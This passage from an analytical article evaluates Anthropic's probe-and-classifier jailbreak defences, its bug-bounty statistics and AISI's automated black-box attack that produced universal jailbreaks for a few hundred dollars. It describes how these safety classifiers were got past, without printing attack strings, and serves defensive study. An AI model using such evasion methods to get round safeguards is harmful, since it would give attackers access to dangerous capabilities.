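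For example, a harmful exchange might have 90 positions in a harmless opening, where the average score is −4, and 10 in a harmful passage, where it is 4. The penalty is about 4.02 at each position in the opening and 0.02 at each position in the passage. With equal weights, the weighted total would be 3.62, and training would push the opening's scores upwards. With the new weights, the opening's 90 positions together get 0.3% of the weight and the total is 0.03, so the probe can keep giving the opening low scores. A probe that never raised an alarm would still be penalised, because the total would be 4.02 if all 100 positions scored −4.

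In a harmless exchange, the same weights increase the penalty for a false alarm. If 99 positions score −4 and one scores 4, that one position gets 97% of the weight, and the penalty is 3.89, compared with 0.06 if all positions were weighted equally. The larger penalty suits a system in which a single high score can stop an answer that the user is already reading.

The 2025 output classifier dealt with the same problem differently. Its training gradually replaced the score at each token with the highest score so far, which also reflects that the system cannot undo a decision to stop. On a probe, the new weighting worked better. The smoothing and the weighting each helped alone, and using both helped most.

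### Do the probe and the classifier make different mistakes?

On the 7,000 exchanges, the probe did better than the smaller text classifier and almost as well as the larger one, which Cunningham and colleagues had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of the three had a threshold set to refuse 0.1% of the chatbot conversations in a public dataset. However, the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions.

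Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. It also did better than averaging the scores of the two text classifiers, although the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the attacks by each detector's score and found that the probe's ranking agreed less with the larger classifier's than the two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. This suggests that the probe helped more because its scores overlapped less with the larger classifier's.

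This supports combining activations with text, with two reservations. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair of detectors on the same exchanges they used to measure the result, though for the probe and the larger classifier an equal split was already close to the best. More seriously, the attackers who produced those exchanges were not targeting this pair of detectors. Wen and colleagues did not test an attack on both kinds of detector at once either. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate Claude's output much more easily than its internal representations. The suffixes that defeated other researchers' probes make that hard to accept as a general rule, although those attackers could see the model's weights and Claude's users cannot.

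### Four systems compared

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system stops any exchange whose final score is above zero. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −5, the final score is 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6, and the answer continues. If the classifier gives only −2, the final score is 0.75 and the system stops the answer. A high probe score can thus stop an answer that the classifier rates as mildly safe, but not one that it rates as clearly safe. As in Google's cascade, a prompt that the probe scores low enough never reaches the classifier.

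The table compares this system with its three predecessors. The first row is a newer build of the 2025 design with separate classifiers. Cost is relative to that build.

| System | Model protected | Relative cost | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
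| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Two text classifiers in stages | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

The reduction in computation is the clearest result, with the final system needing about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier and an eighth as much as the two-stage text system. Newer models and better software cut computation roughly threefold, and most of the remaining reduction comes from having the probe handle nearly all the traffic. According to Anthropic, the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Opus 4.

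Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But that older figure came from a different set of rules and a sample of 5,000 conversations. Compared with the newer build of the same design, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less traffic than the final one. Cunningham and colleagues also counted refusals for the first three systems in the first week of use, but ran the final one for a month from 1 December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on it.

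A rate of 0.05% is low for a detector that can stop answers by itself. The probe Google selected flagged 0.7% of everyday coding prompts, though it had the harder task of spotting requests for help with cyberattacks.

### How little 21 vulnerabilities can settle

A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight forbidden questions. The rate of such vulnerabilities fell from 1.9 to 0.5 per 100,000 queries, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final system is the most robust of the four. The counts are too small to rank the systems with much confidence.

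Suppose the fourth system were exactly as vulnerable as the third. At the third system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.74 vulnerabilities on average. If they occur at random, the chance of seeing none or one is

$$e^{-1.74}\,(1 + 1.74) \approx 0.48$$

Testers would therefore have found at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time with no improvement, and about 12% of the time even at the first system's rate. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is compatible with true rates from about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000 queries, a range that includes the rates of all four systems in the table.

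Combining the rows gives fair evidence that reading prompt and answer together, as the exchange classifier does, makes a system harder to break. The three systems that did this had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, while the system that judged prompt and answer separately had 13 in 695,000. If all four were equally vulnerable, the system that judged them separately would have had 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4% of the time. The combined figures don't show whether adding the probe made the system harder to break.

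These calculations treat every query as an independent attempt. But one person may send thousands of variations on a single idea, so there are far fewer independent attempts than queries, and the uncertainty is greater than calculated.

The contests also changed. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to \$35,000, paid more for universal attacks, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes. These changes should have helped the attackers, except perhaps the new questions. But participants no longer had to spend credits on queries, so they may have sent more queries per idea, which would lower the rate without making the system safer. The protected model changed too, from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter little, because earlier work suggested that the classifiers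 provide most of the protection.

The time it took to find a vulnerability doesn't rank the systems consistently either. The one attack on the final system took 30 hours, longer than the quickest attack on any other system. But the only attack that got answers to all eight questions from the system with the exchange classifier took 100 hours, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four such attacks on the first system. Participants reported these times themselves.

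Counts from a contest may also miss the most capable attackers. In the third system's contest, no single jailbreak answered every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model. But experts working outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for that system, using substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody found one in the fourth system's contest, which lasted an estimated 1,736 hours. One may still exist, since contestants also missed those of the third system.

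### An automated attack for a few hundred dollars

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the first fully automated attack known to have produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attacker had black-box access and learned only whether the system had blocked each attempt. The attack took about 660,000 queries and cost roughly \$330.

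AISI marked the answers to a set of harmful biology questions against checklists of technical details. The average score was 0% without the attack and 25.5% with it, and better prompting raised that to 68%. The same method cost about \$210 against the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5 and produced an average score of 75.6%.

The number of queries is close to the 695,000 that all the participants sent to the first system in the table. A contest among people tests how hard it is to come up with a good idea, but automation can replace some of those ideas with a large number of attempts. The low price excludes most of the work behind the attack. Developing it took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with AISI's help. AISI also used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. An ordinary customer who repeatedly triggered the classifier would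 probably lose access long before the attack succeeded.

AISI therefore recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many queries, since a better classifier for single exchanges may only make the search longer. Anthropic and OpenAI developed countermeasures to this attack before AISI published it.

Anthropic researchers tested the attack again in May 2026 (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*). They ran it against the company's deployed classifiers, then tried the resulting jailbreaks on 25 harmful biology prompts with each of three Claude models. The exchange classifier missed between 92% and 100% of the exchanges, depending on the model. Only one of the study's 27 other jailbreaks came close without greatly reducing the model's ability, with 84% of exchanges getting past the classifier on two of the three models.

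Zhu and colleagues counted every exchange that the classifier let through, whether or not the answer was useful to an attacker, so this figure is not an attack success rate. They also scored the exchanges with the exchange classifier, so it is unclear how much a probe in front of it would have helped. But the result shows that reading the prompt and answer together is not enough to stop a persistent automated attacker.

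Attacks that confuse a classifier often confuse the protected model too, as with the fall from 74.2% to 32.3% on science questions, but the study also found that this effect offers less protection when the model is more capable. Zhu and colleagues measured the loss for all 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its score on average. The much stronger Opus 4.6, when allowed to think at length, lost 7.7% on average and 2% under AISI's attack. More capable models are better at understanding disguised requests.

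Results may differ on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training worked as an agent, and a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40%. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less dangerous.

### Wider margins for Fable 5

Anthropic has accepted many more false alarms with its more recent models because they can do more damage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, says that all the company's recent leading models have classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. Fable 5 added classifiers that detect topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model or build competing ones. When one of these new classifiers is triggered, an older model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

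Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This "safety margin" is meant to ensure that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless or borderline material. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, informally estimated that about 5% of ordinary queries set off the model's safeguards. That is a hundred times the 0.05% reported for the January system, though these safeguards cover far more subjects.

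A false alarm does less harm when the system falls back to another model. Jain and colleagues had proposed a similar approach for perplexity filters. For a programmer, an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better than a refusal, though it is not what they asked for.

The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release, having learned that Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker public models could do the same.

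The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, and it restored access on 1 July. It acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, a side effect that Zhang and colleagues also saw when they retrained a guard for web agents. The 99% figure is a static result for one known method.

People also disagree about what counts as breaking these safeguards. In June a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots in which Fable 5 appeared to give useful information on sensitive topics. Anthropic replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, SecurityWeek reported. At the end of that month, the company said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

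To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. AISI's attack would probably score high on range of tasks, since it worked on questions AISI had not used to develop it, and low on ease of obtaining, because AISI withheld the attack strings, the code and some details of the method.
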